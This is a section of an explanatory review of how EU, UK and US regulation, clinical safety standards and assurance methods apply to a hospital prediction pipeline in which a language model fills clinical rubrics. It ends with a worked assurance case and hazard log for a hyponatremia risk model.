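### Data and documentation

Article 10 covers the data that a *provider*, usually the manufacturer, uses to train, validate and test the system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also manage how the data are prepared, state its assumptions about what the data measure, and look for gaps and harmful biases.

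In Demirel and colleagues' pipeline, the predictor trains on filled rubrics or on embeddings of them. Filling the rubrics is therefore part of preparing the training data, and a provider that hasn't compared a sample with the charts can hardly claim that the rubrics are as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't require that comparison or set a maximum error rate. Under its rule on assumptions, the provider would also have to state whether "NA" means that a test was normal, missing or never ordered.

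It is harder to say whether the rules on training data cover the 40 patients whose records determined the rubric's fields. Article 3(29) defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and putting 40 records in a prompt doesn't change GPT-5 mini's parameters. Read literally, the requirement that training data be representative therefore doesn't apply to these patients. A notified body could still ask about them, because Annex IV requires an account of the main design choices.

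Annex IV lists what the technical documentation under Article 11 must contain. For a description pipeline, the most relevant items are:

- the versions of the software and any requirements for updating it
- the development steps, including how the provider used pre-trained systems from third parties
- the general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- how the components feed into each other
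- where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test procedures, with dated and signed reports
- an assessment of the human oversight measures

The annex doesn't mention prompts, rubrics or parser scripts, but the prompts contain much of this pipeline's design, and a provider could not properly describe the logic without them. The hyponatremia file should therefore include the full rubric, every prompt, both scripts and the exact versions of GPT-5 mini and the embedding model. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. That is probably much longer than a commercial language model will stay available, so later investigators may be able to read the prompts but not rerun them.

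### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify possible risks, detect substantial changes, and monitor the product in use. The Act leaves most of the detail to the provider and lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for medical software, so a general duty to keep every filled rubric or provenance link would have to be inferred.

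In some cases, it is reasonable to infer from the purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act that a log should at least record which fields the software failed to read. Suppose a script fails to read "131 mEq/L" and a patient with falling sodium gets a low score. If the log contains only the time, the software version and the score, an investigator can tell that the system ran normally but not that it lost the sodium result.

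The table shows how these duties could work for the sodium case.

| Item | Where to keep it | Who needs it | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, prompts and scripts | Technical documentation | Notified body and authorities | Not named, but Annex IV requires the design they contain |
| Version of each model | Documentation, and the log of each run | The same, and the hospital | Annex IV names versions; logging them for each run is an inference |
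| Failed fields and other errors | Log | Manufacturer and hospital | Follows closely from the purposes in Article 12 |
| Filled rubric | Patient record, with a reference in the log | Clinicians and investigators | No explicit duty |
| Provenance links | With the filled rubric | Clinicians and investigators | No explicit duty |

Providers and hospitals each have to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the hypertension model, which predicts a diagnosis within a year, because the hospital would delete the logs before it knew whether the predictions were right.

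### Patient text in the logs

The logs of a description pipeline can easily become a second collection of medical records. A developer who stores complete prompts to find faults would also store each patient's serialized record, perhaps under weaker access rules than the hospital's record system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the AI Act and treats health data as a special category. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and forbids keeping them in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

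It is better to keep the filled rubric in the patient record and put only an identifier, the versions, the time and any error codes in the log. The log can also include a *hash*, a short code computed from the rubric's text that almost certainly changes if the text changes. A hash can confirm that the rubric is unaltered, but it can't be used to reconstruct a lost one.

If a script fills the rubric, the hospital can delete the result and later recreate it from the same version of the record. A language model may write something different the second time, so the hospital has to keep the model's text if it wants to know what the predictor received. This makes it harder to limit the storage of patient data.

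Checks for bias also need sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias.

### Information and human oversight

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for *deployers*, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for specific groups. A provider that quoted only Demirel and colleagues' laboratory results from the balanced test sets would mislead a hospital, even though the figures are correct.

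Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unusually
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

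The duty on automation bias is to enable awareness of it, so a company might argue that a warning in the manual or an hour of training is enough. That argument fits the wording of the duty better than its purpose. Biro and colleagues' experiment with draft replies suggests that letting physicians edit a text isn't enough to make them catch its errors.

If a manufacturer presents the filled rubric as its main oversight measure, Annex IV requires an assessment of that measure. Article 14 doesn't require an experiment on error detection, but a test with planted errors would be far better evidence than a survey of whether clinicians liked the display.

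### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate, perform consistently throughout its life, and be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies. A script that writes 0.0 after any error, as in Demirel and colleagues' pipeline, would be hard to defend under the resilience requirement.

The article doesn't specify whether accuracy covers the description or only the final score. A filled rubric that doctors see is arguably an output whose accuracy the manufacturer should declare. The case is weaker for a rubric that doctors don't see.

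Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change to the language model is a *substantial modification* if it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The provider can describe planned changes in advance, much as in the FDA's change control plans.

### The hospital's duties and the patient's rights

Under Article 26, a hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report risks to the provider and, so far as it controls the input data, ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that changes its laboratory units from mmol/L to mEq/L should therefore check how the change affects the rubric, even if the vendor wrote the script.

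"Support" could include enough time to review the entries, which emergency physicians rarely have, but the Act sets no minimum.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which excludes software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The woman with falling sodium would therefore normally have no claim under Article 86, but a patient whom an emergency triage system placed at the back of the queue might.

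The GDPR separately gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone. The rule usually doesn't cover a decision that involves a doctor, but it may if the doctor merely follows the score. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation. It suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

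Changing the sodium entry and running the predictor again would produce that kind of explanation. A hospital that kept only the chart and the final score couldn't do this reliably, because it would no longer have the description that the predictor used.

### Whether the law requires readable features

No article of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to use features that people can read. The case for such a requirement rests on Articles 13 and 14. A doctor who does not know what produced a score may be unable to interpret it correctly or recognize when it is wrong. Recital 72, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. A design that leaves the doctor with nothing to examine would be hard to defend if the developer could get nearly the same accuracy from named features.

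The opposite reading is that the hospital needs adequate information and workable oversight, which a provider can supply in several ways. Interpreting a score can mean knowing what it predicts, over what period, for which patients and how reliably. The AI Act requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions available interpretation tools, which suggests that lawmakers expected people to need tools for some models because they can't read those models directly.

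The drafting history supports this reading. In 2023, Parliament wanted providers to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable, but the final law omits that demand. Summaries can overstate the duty. For example, GMP Publishing's *Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices* lists "obligations for transparency and explainability of AI behavior" among the topics of the MDCG guidance, but Article 13 contains no general duty to make a model explainable.

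The second reading fits the text better. An embedding model could comply if it had thorough validation, clear instructions and effective monitoring. A pipeline with readable rubrics could fail because nobody had measured the rubrics' errors. But a manufacturer that relies on readability to meet its oversight duty has to show both that doctors understand the entries and that the score depends on them.

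### Proposals to change how the AI Act covers devices

The AI Act's high-risk requirements could change again before they start applying to medical devices in August 2028. Medical devices are currently in Section A of Annex I, which covers products that must meet the requirements directly. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission applied specific ones through further legislation.

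Parliament tried to make the same move through the omnibus, and Medical Device Network reports that a large majority voted for it on 26 March 2026. The Council wanted both laws to keep applying in parallel, and according to MedTech Europe, an industry association, the Council prevailed. The omnibus may still allow limits on AI Act duties where device law already provides equivalent protection.

MedTech Europe supports the move to Section B. Its article *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already be shown to be clinically valid and be monitored after release, so a separate AI assessment would add work without making patients safer. The article also says the duties on logging, transparency and oversight would stay intact within the device assessment.

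The advocacy group Health Action International, by contrast, warns in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap.

The disagreement depends largely on what the further legislation would contain. MedTech Europe is right that two assessments could examine the same evidence. But the MDR has no counterpart to the six-month minimum for logs or the explicit duty on automation bias. If the Commission didn't carry these over, a manufacturer could stop offering such logs without breaking device law, and hospitals would have to require them by contract.

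The reform would also revise how the law classifies medical software, according to *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026). A product that moved down to class I would normally not need a notified body, in which case it would fall outside Article 6(1) even if devices stayed in Section A.

The reform isn't law yet. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, criticized the committee's position for allowing exceptions from the AI Act and reducing independent checks. Until the reform passes, manufacturers have to plan for the full high-risk duties from August 2028.

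## Hospital assurance, safety standards and a worked assurance case

Device approval allows a manufacturer to sell a prediction model, but each hospital still has to decide whether the model is safe enough for its own patients. *Assurance* is the work of collecting evidence for that decision and finding someone to sign off on it. An *assurance case* arranges the evidence as an argument. It starts with the claim that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence.

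England has a formal system for hospital assurance, with named documents and a named person at both the supplier and the hospital. Hospitals in the United States mostly set their own procedures.

### England's clinical risk standards

DCB0129 covers the manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may run workshops to look for hazards, judge the evidence that risks are under control, and review the safety documents. A small general practice with nobody qualified can ask its commissioning organisation for help.

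The two main documents are the *hazard log*, which lists the ways a product could contribute to harm, and the *clinical safety case report*, which uses the log to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer's officer approves the report on the product, and the hospital's officer approves a second report on the product's local use. Some suppliers also submit their documents to a national safety group, which can issue a "Clinical Authority to Release", according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. NHS England requires these suppliers' logs to track each hazard from detection to monitoring and to have version control or timestamps.

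NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* concerns a specification for connecting decision support software. The national safety group fully endorsed the safety work, but the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software remained responsible for the risk.

England's DCB0129 standard contains the most useful rule for a hospital considering a description pipeline. According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service, the manufacturer must give the hospital its DCB0129 safety case report. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, lets the manufacturer keep its files private and disclose only the remaining risks. A safety officer can use the DCB0129 report to check whether the manufacturer considered a wrong entry in a filled rubric as a hazard. The service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical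 risk management standards* advises against adopting technology that doesn't meet the standards.

In practice the standards are weaker than this suggests. The current versions date from 2018, and health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 made it possible to require compliance, including from IT suppliers, but the requirement will probably take effect only when NHS England revises the standards. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants consistently considered the current compliance mechanisms insufficient. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified AI governance as a gap. The consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

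Neither standard has specific requirements for text that one model writes for another. A hazard log can still cover it well, because the safety officer starts from a possible harm and works back through its causes. For example, the officer might trace a delayed sodium test to a low score, the low score to a missing thiazide, and the missing thiazide to a prescription that the language model overlooked.

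### The MHRA's position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK and is still working out its rules for AI. In September 2025 it set up an independent National Commission to advise on them. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People usually answer such calls because they have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

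The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under one of them, a new model would first run under close supervision and be given fuller authorisation based on its results. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates of learner drivers. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers. None of this is in force yet. A cross-government response is to follow separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

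HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports two proposals that would matter for description pipelines. The Commission wants a way for the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance, which could cover a new rubric or language model. It also wants contracts to set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital must each provide. HTN's account does not specifically address intermediate outputs.

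The Commission also questions how many products reach the market with little outside review. Manufacturers declare many AI products to be Class I devices, the lowest risk class, without independent assessment. Device law in Great Britain still follows older European rules, under which software that informs a doctor often falls into Class I. The sodium model would probably be at least Class IIa in the European Union and need assessment by a notified body.

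According to HTN, MHRA guidance on ambient voice technology, which writes notes from recorded consultations, doesn't class products as medical devices if they are intended solely for tasks such as transcribing or summarising conversations for a clinician to review. A product that writes patient summaries might be excluded too, but not if a predictor turns the summary into a risk score, because the product's purpose is then no longer just to summarise.

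In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, particularly welcomed a recommendation on human factors. It supports MHRA guidance that would help manufacturers consider human factors when they design and test software. Such guidance could cover whether clinicians notice errors in feature descriptions, which manufacturers currently have little reason to measure.

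### AMLAS and BS 30440

The English standards specify the documents but not how to argue that a machine learning model is safe. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for that, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS. It has six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the larger system and the hazards it could contribute to.
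2. Turn these into safety requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify how the developer built and trained the model.
5. Verify the model against the requirements, with data that the developers haven't used.
6. Show that the model still meets the requirements after installation.

Each stage has a template for part of the argument, and the completed templates form the safety case for the model.

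In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a model that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis. They defined four kinds of hazardous treatment decision and counted how often the model and clinicians made them. The model made three of the four kinds less often than clinicians did, and the difference for the fourth wasn't significant. The researchers then changed the training to penalise these decisions, which made the model safer without reducing its performance. These comparisons used historical records, so they don't show how clinicians would act on the model's recommendations.

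AMLAS has no special category for an intermediate description, but a developer can apply the method to each model separately. For the predictor, the filled rubrics count as data, so stage 3 requires evidence that they are accurate and complete. For the language model, stage 2 would produce requirements such as "report every current thiazide". Stages 3 and 4 are then hard to satisfy, because a developer that rents GPT-5 mini can't examine the model's training data or justify how OpenAI built it. The developer has to rely much more on stage 5, testing the language model's entries directly.

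BS 30440, a British standard from 2023, is a framework for validating healthcare AI from the original idea to monitoring in use. An outside assessor can audit a product against it, and a hospital could make a successful audit a condition of purchase. The standard treats the product as a whole, so a product could pass without anyone comparing a language model's entries with the charts. The hospital should ask for that comparison separately.

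### Joint Commission and CHAI

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems and technology companies. Their 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias assessment and training. It is for organisations that use AI and doesn't direct how developers build or validate their tools.

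Several of its recommendations apply to descriptions even though it doesn't mention them:

- ask the vendor how it tested the tool, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents local patients
- compare AI outputs with known parameters
- arrange for the vendor to report model changes that could require an unplanned performance check
- treat a major loss of performance after an update as a patient safety event

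The second recommendation calls for a chart comparison if "outputs" includes the filled rubric, but if the word means only the final score, a hospital could follow the guidance without checking any of the rubric's entries. The guidance also recommends more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions than for administrative ones.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification. It examines how an organisation governs and monitors AI but doesn't validate individual products, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains. A hospital's certification therefore isn't evidence that any particular rubric is accurate. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply, even without Joint Commission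 accreditation.

CHAI's playbooks cover eight areas, including third-party management and the AI lifecycle. CHAI presents them as baseline controls that each organisation has to interpret for its own setting. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list "version control & change management" under the first area, AI policy. This may refer to versions of the hospital's policy rather than the model, so a hospital that uses a commercial language model should write its own rule about model updates.

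### What published studies have to report

Hospitals often start with a model's published study. Four sets of guidelines help them judge whether the study contains enough information, and several of their items fit feature descriptions well.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reports on clinical prediction models. Researchers should define every predictor and state how and when they measured it. If measuring a predictor takes subjective judgement, they should also give the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who judged it. In a description pipeline, the judge is a language model, so the closest equivalent to these details is the model's exact version and measured accuracy. Another item covers how users should handle input data that are missing or of poor quality. Researchers should disclose there if a script writes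 0.0 after an error, which is a poor way to handle missing data.

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) adapted the checklist for language models in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline*. It calls for the model's name and version, the settings used to generate text, how the researchers designed the prompts, and what data they used to develop them. The last item covers the 40 patients behind each of Demirel and colleagues' rubrics, even though the European definition of training data probably doesn't. Their paper reports its prompts well, printing them and explaining how the program selects the 40 patients. A hospital would also need the dated version of GPT-5 mini, because a vendor can change a model without changing its name.

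*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers appraise a finished study. Its questions about predictors include whether researchers assessed them the same way for all patients, without knowing the outcome, and whether they would be available at the time of prediction. The first question is easier to answer for a shared rubric than for free-form summaries.

Traceability is one of six principles in *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), an international consensus guideline. This principle covers risk management, documentation, quality control of inputs and outputs, regular audits and logs over the system's lifetime. The guideline doesn't specifically require a link from each statement to an entry in the patient's record, so a pipeline could follow the principle and still leave a doctor unable to find where "Diabetes: No" came from.

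### A claim for the hyponatremia model

Demirel and colleagues recommend privacy safeguards and monitoring for clinical use, but they don't specify what a hospital would have to show. The hypothetical case below does this for a design in which GPT-5 mini fills in the hyponatremia rubric, a script converts the completed rubric to a table, and boosted trees compute the risk. The paper's table version uses rubrics that a script filled in, so the hospital couldn't use its accuracy figures for this design.

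**Intended use.** Every week, the software scores adult outpatients who have a routine sodium test planned within the next month. If a patient's risk exceeds a threshold, it suggests that the doctor consider an earlier test. It never suggests delaying or skipping a test, and it doesn't cover emergency or intensive care.

**Top claim.** For this use, the software is acceptably safe compared with leaving every test on its planned date.

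The claim is easier to support because the software can only move tests earlier. If the model misses a patient, she still gets her test on the original date. The main remaining harms are unnecessary blood tests and doctors being reassured when the software doesn't flag a patient.

The difference in timing between the benchmark and the hospital's intended use would defeat the top claim. In the benchmark, the model predicts the result of a test that a doctor has already ordered, and the last step may be only hours before the result. The hospital wants a prediction up to a month before the test. A thiazide prescribed in the second week would change the risk after the software had computed it. The developer therefore has to retrain and test the model with predictions made at the intended time, however good the published AUROC is.

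### Six sub-claims and how they could fail

Each sub-claim corresponds to one of the six properties of an auditable description.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable:** clinicians understand the entries | Five clinicians separately explain the same 20 entries | They give different meanings |
| **Traceable:** each entry leads to its source | A program tests every link, and a clinician opens a sample | Links lead to the wrong result, or "No" has no source |
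| **Accurate and complete:** the entries match the chart | Chart review, with separate results for sodium, thiazides and each patient group | Too many thiazides are missing, or one group has far more errors |
| **Repeatable:** the same record gives the same entries | Five runs on 200 records | Patients cross the threshold from one run to the next |
| **Used by the predictor:** the score depends on the entries | Changes to sodium and drug entries, followed by new scores | A model that sees only which fields are empty does nearly as well |
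| **Correctable:** a correction lasts | A clinician corrects entries, and the software runs again a week later | The language model restores the old error |

The first sub-claim looks safest. Demirel and colleagues found that the hyponatremia features follow the steps doctors use to investigate low sodium. Doctors first check whether high glucose has made the sodium look artificially low, then use urine tests to look for the cause. The rubric collects the data for both steps.

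The paper gives the column "glucose-type-blood-present" as an example of one that reflects the level of glucose in the blood, but the name suggests that it records only whether the patient has a blood glucose result. If so, a patient with normal glucose and one with dangerously high glucose could have the same value. Reading the script would settle the question. The example shows why the evidence for readability has to come from people who explain the entries in their own words, without help from the developer.

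The resemblance to the diagnostic steps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because clinicians use those steps to find out why a patient's sodium is low, while the model predicts whether it will be low.

The hospital needs a limit on errors, which it can derive from the harm they would cause. Suppose the software scores 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,500 take a thiazide. If the language model omits the drug for 2% of those 1,500, 30 patients have an incomplete rubric. If the omission pushes a third of these patients below the threshold, 10 lose a suggested early test. If one in ten of them develops low sodium before the planned date, the omissions delay about one diagnosis a year.

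A hospital that accepts this would set the limit at 2%. A review of about 150 patients who take a thiazide could support the claim if it found no omissions. The weak point is the share of patients who fall below the threshold, which the developer has to measure by deleting the drug from complete rubrics and recomputing the scores.

The last sub-claim is easy to overlook. If a doctor changes "Prior hyponatremia: No" to "Yes" in the rubric but not in the patient's record, GPT-5 mini will read the same record next week and probably write "No" again. The hospital has to store the correction where the language model will read it, or have the program apply it after each run.

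Even if all six sub-claims hold, the top claim doesn't follow. The rubric could be perfect while the predictor is badly calibrated, or the early tests could overwhelm the laboratory. The case also needs sub-claims about calibration and ranking in the hospital's own outpatients, results for each patient group, and the clinic's capacity to act.

### The hazard log

The log approaches the same system from the side of possible harm.

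| Hazard | Cause | Effect | Control | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thiazide is missing from the rubric | The language model overlooks the prescription | The score is too low, and the patient gets no early test | Compare the rubric with the coded prescriptions before scoring | Weekly count of mismatches |
| A sodium result disappears without an error message | The laboratory reports it in new units, which the script doesn't recognize | The patient looks untested | Withhold the score if the database has a recent sodium and the table doesn't | Share of missing sodium values at each clinic |
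| Many descriptions change at once | The vendor updates the language model | Scores shift although the patients haven't changed | Use a fixed version, and compare 1,000 stored records before any switch | Daily run on 50 stored records, with an alert for unusual changes |
| The score uses a wrong sodium value | The laboratory corrects a mix-up after the software has run | The doctor acts on a false trend, or misses a real one | Run the software again after any correction | Count of scores based on results that later changed |
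| The software's silence reassures the doctor | Automation bias | The doctor cancels a planned test or discounts symptoms | Show only suggestions for earlier tests, never "low risk" | Cancelled tests before and after introduction |

The safety officer rates each hazard before and after its control. An example matrix in the guidance to the English standards combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood into a risk from 1 to 5. A seizure from which one patient soon recovers counts as "considerable" harm. Its risk is 3, which is undesirable, if the likelihood is "medium", and 2, which can be acceptable, if the likelihood is "low". The likelihood is mostly a guess before the software has run anywhere, so the officer should revise it once the monitoring produces data.

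The monitoring also has to be detailed enough to catch faults that affect only a few patients. Suppose the hospital scores 200 patients a day and 3% normally have no sodium value, which is about six patients. If a laboratory that handles a quarter of the tests changes its units, the number rises to about 55, which would be obvious. If the change affects only a clinic with two patients a day, the total rises from six to eight, which could easily be chance. A separate count for each clinic would reveal this fault within days, because every patient at that clinic would lack a sodium value.

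### Which claims need a readable description

A readable description directly supports the first sub-claim and part of the third. For example, a cardiologist reading the hyponatremia rubric can notice that heart failure is missing. Readable entries also make the second sub-claim possible, because a provenance link must start from a statement.

The remaining evidence comes from experiments. Clinicians can't tell from reading the rubric how often GPT-5 mini misses a thiazide, whether it would give the same answers a week later, or how much the predictor uses those answers. Those who like the rubric may even be less inclined to run these experiments.

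An embedding of the serialized record could meet the sub-claims about repeatability and correction at least as well as the rubric. The tests of calibration, patient groups and clinic capacity would be the same for both designs because they need only scores and outcomes. But an embedding has no entries to read, link or check, so its developer would have to build the case without the sub-claims that depend on them.

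How much this weakens the case depends on the controls, and none of the five in the hazard log relies on a doctor reading the filled rubric. The first two rely on its named fields, because a program can compare an entry such as "thiazide: none" with the pharmacy's data. For an embedding, a program could run the same comparison on the serialized text, but this would confirm only that the drug was in the input. In this example, the strongest safety argument for the rubric is that software can check it for every patient every week, which doctors don't have time to do.

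### Confirmation bias

The engineer Nancy Leveson criticizes the assurance-case approach itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and an assurance case begins with the conclusion that the system is safe. Its writers then search for support, often under pressure to release the product. Leveson argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

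The standard example of a failed safety case is that of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

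The same could happen with the hyponatremia model. A vendor could fill the evidence column with a satisfaction survey, two attractive examples and an average AUROC, and the case would look complete.

Defenders reply that this is a reason to write better cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and focused on the real risks. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that the writers of a case list every reason they can think of why a claim might be false. Their confidence in the claim grows only as evidence removes these reasons. If they list eight and remove six, they record this as "6|8", so that readers can see that two remain. The last column of the sub-claims table applies the same idea.

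This answers part of the criticism, but a list of doubts contains only what its writers thought of, and a vendor can choose eight easy ones. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as one that would invalidate the whole case. Even Feng and colleagues, who were looking for faults, took three rounds to find the gap between their two campuses.

An independent reviewer probably helps more than the format of the assurance case. The hospital could give the case to someone who gains nothing from the purchase, along with access to the software and a few days to try to disprove any one of the sub-claims. If the reviewer deletes the thiazide from 100 rubrics and the scores hardly change, the hospital has learned something the vendor had little reason to look for. But neither side of the debate has much experimental evidence, and nobody has tested whether hospitals that write assurance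 cases for prediction models choose safer ones.
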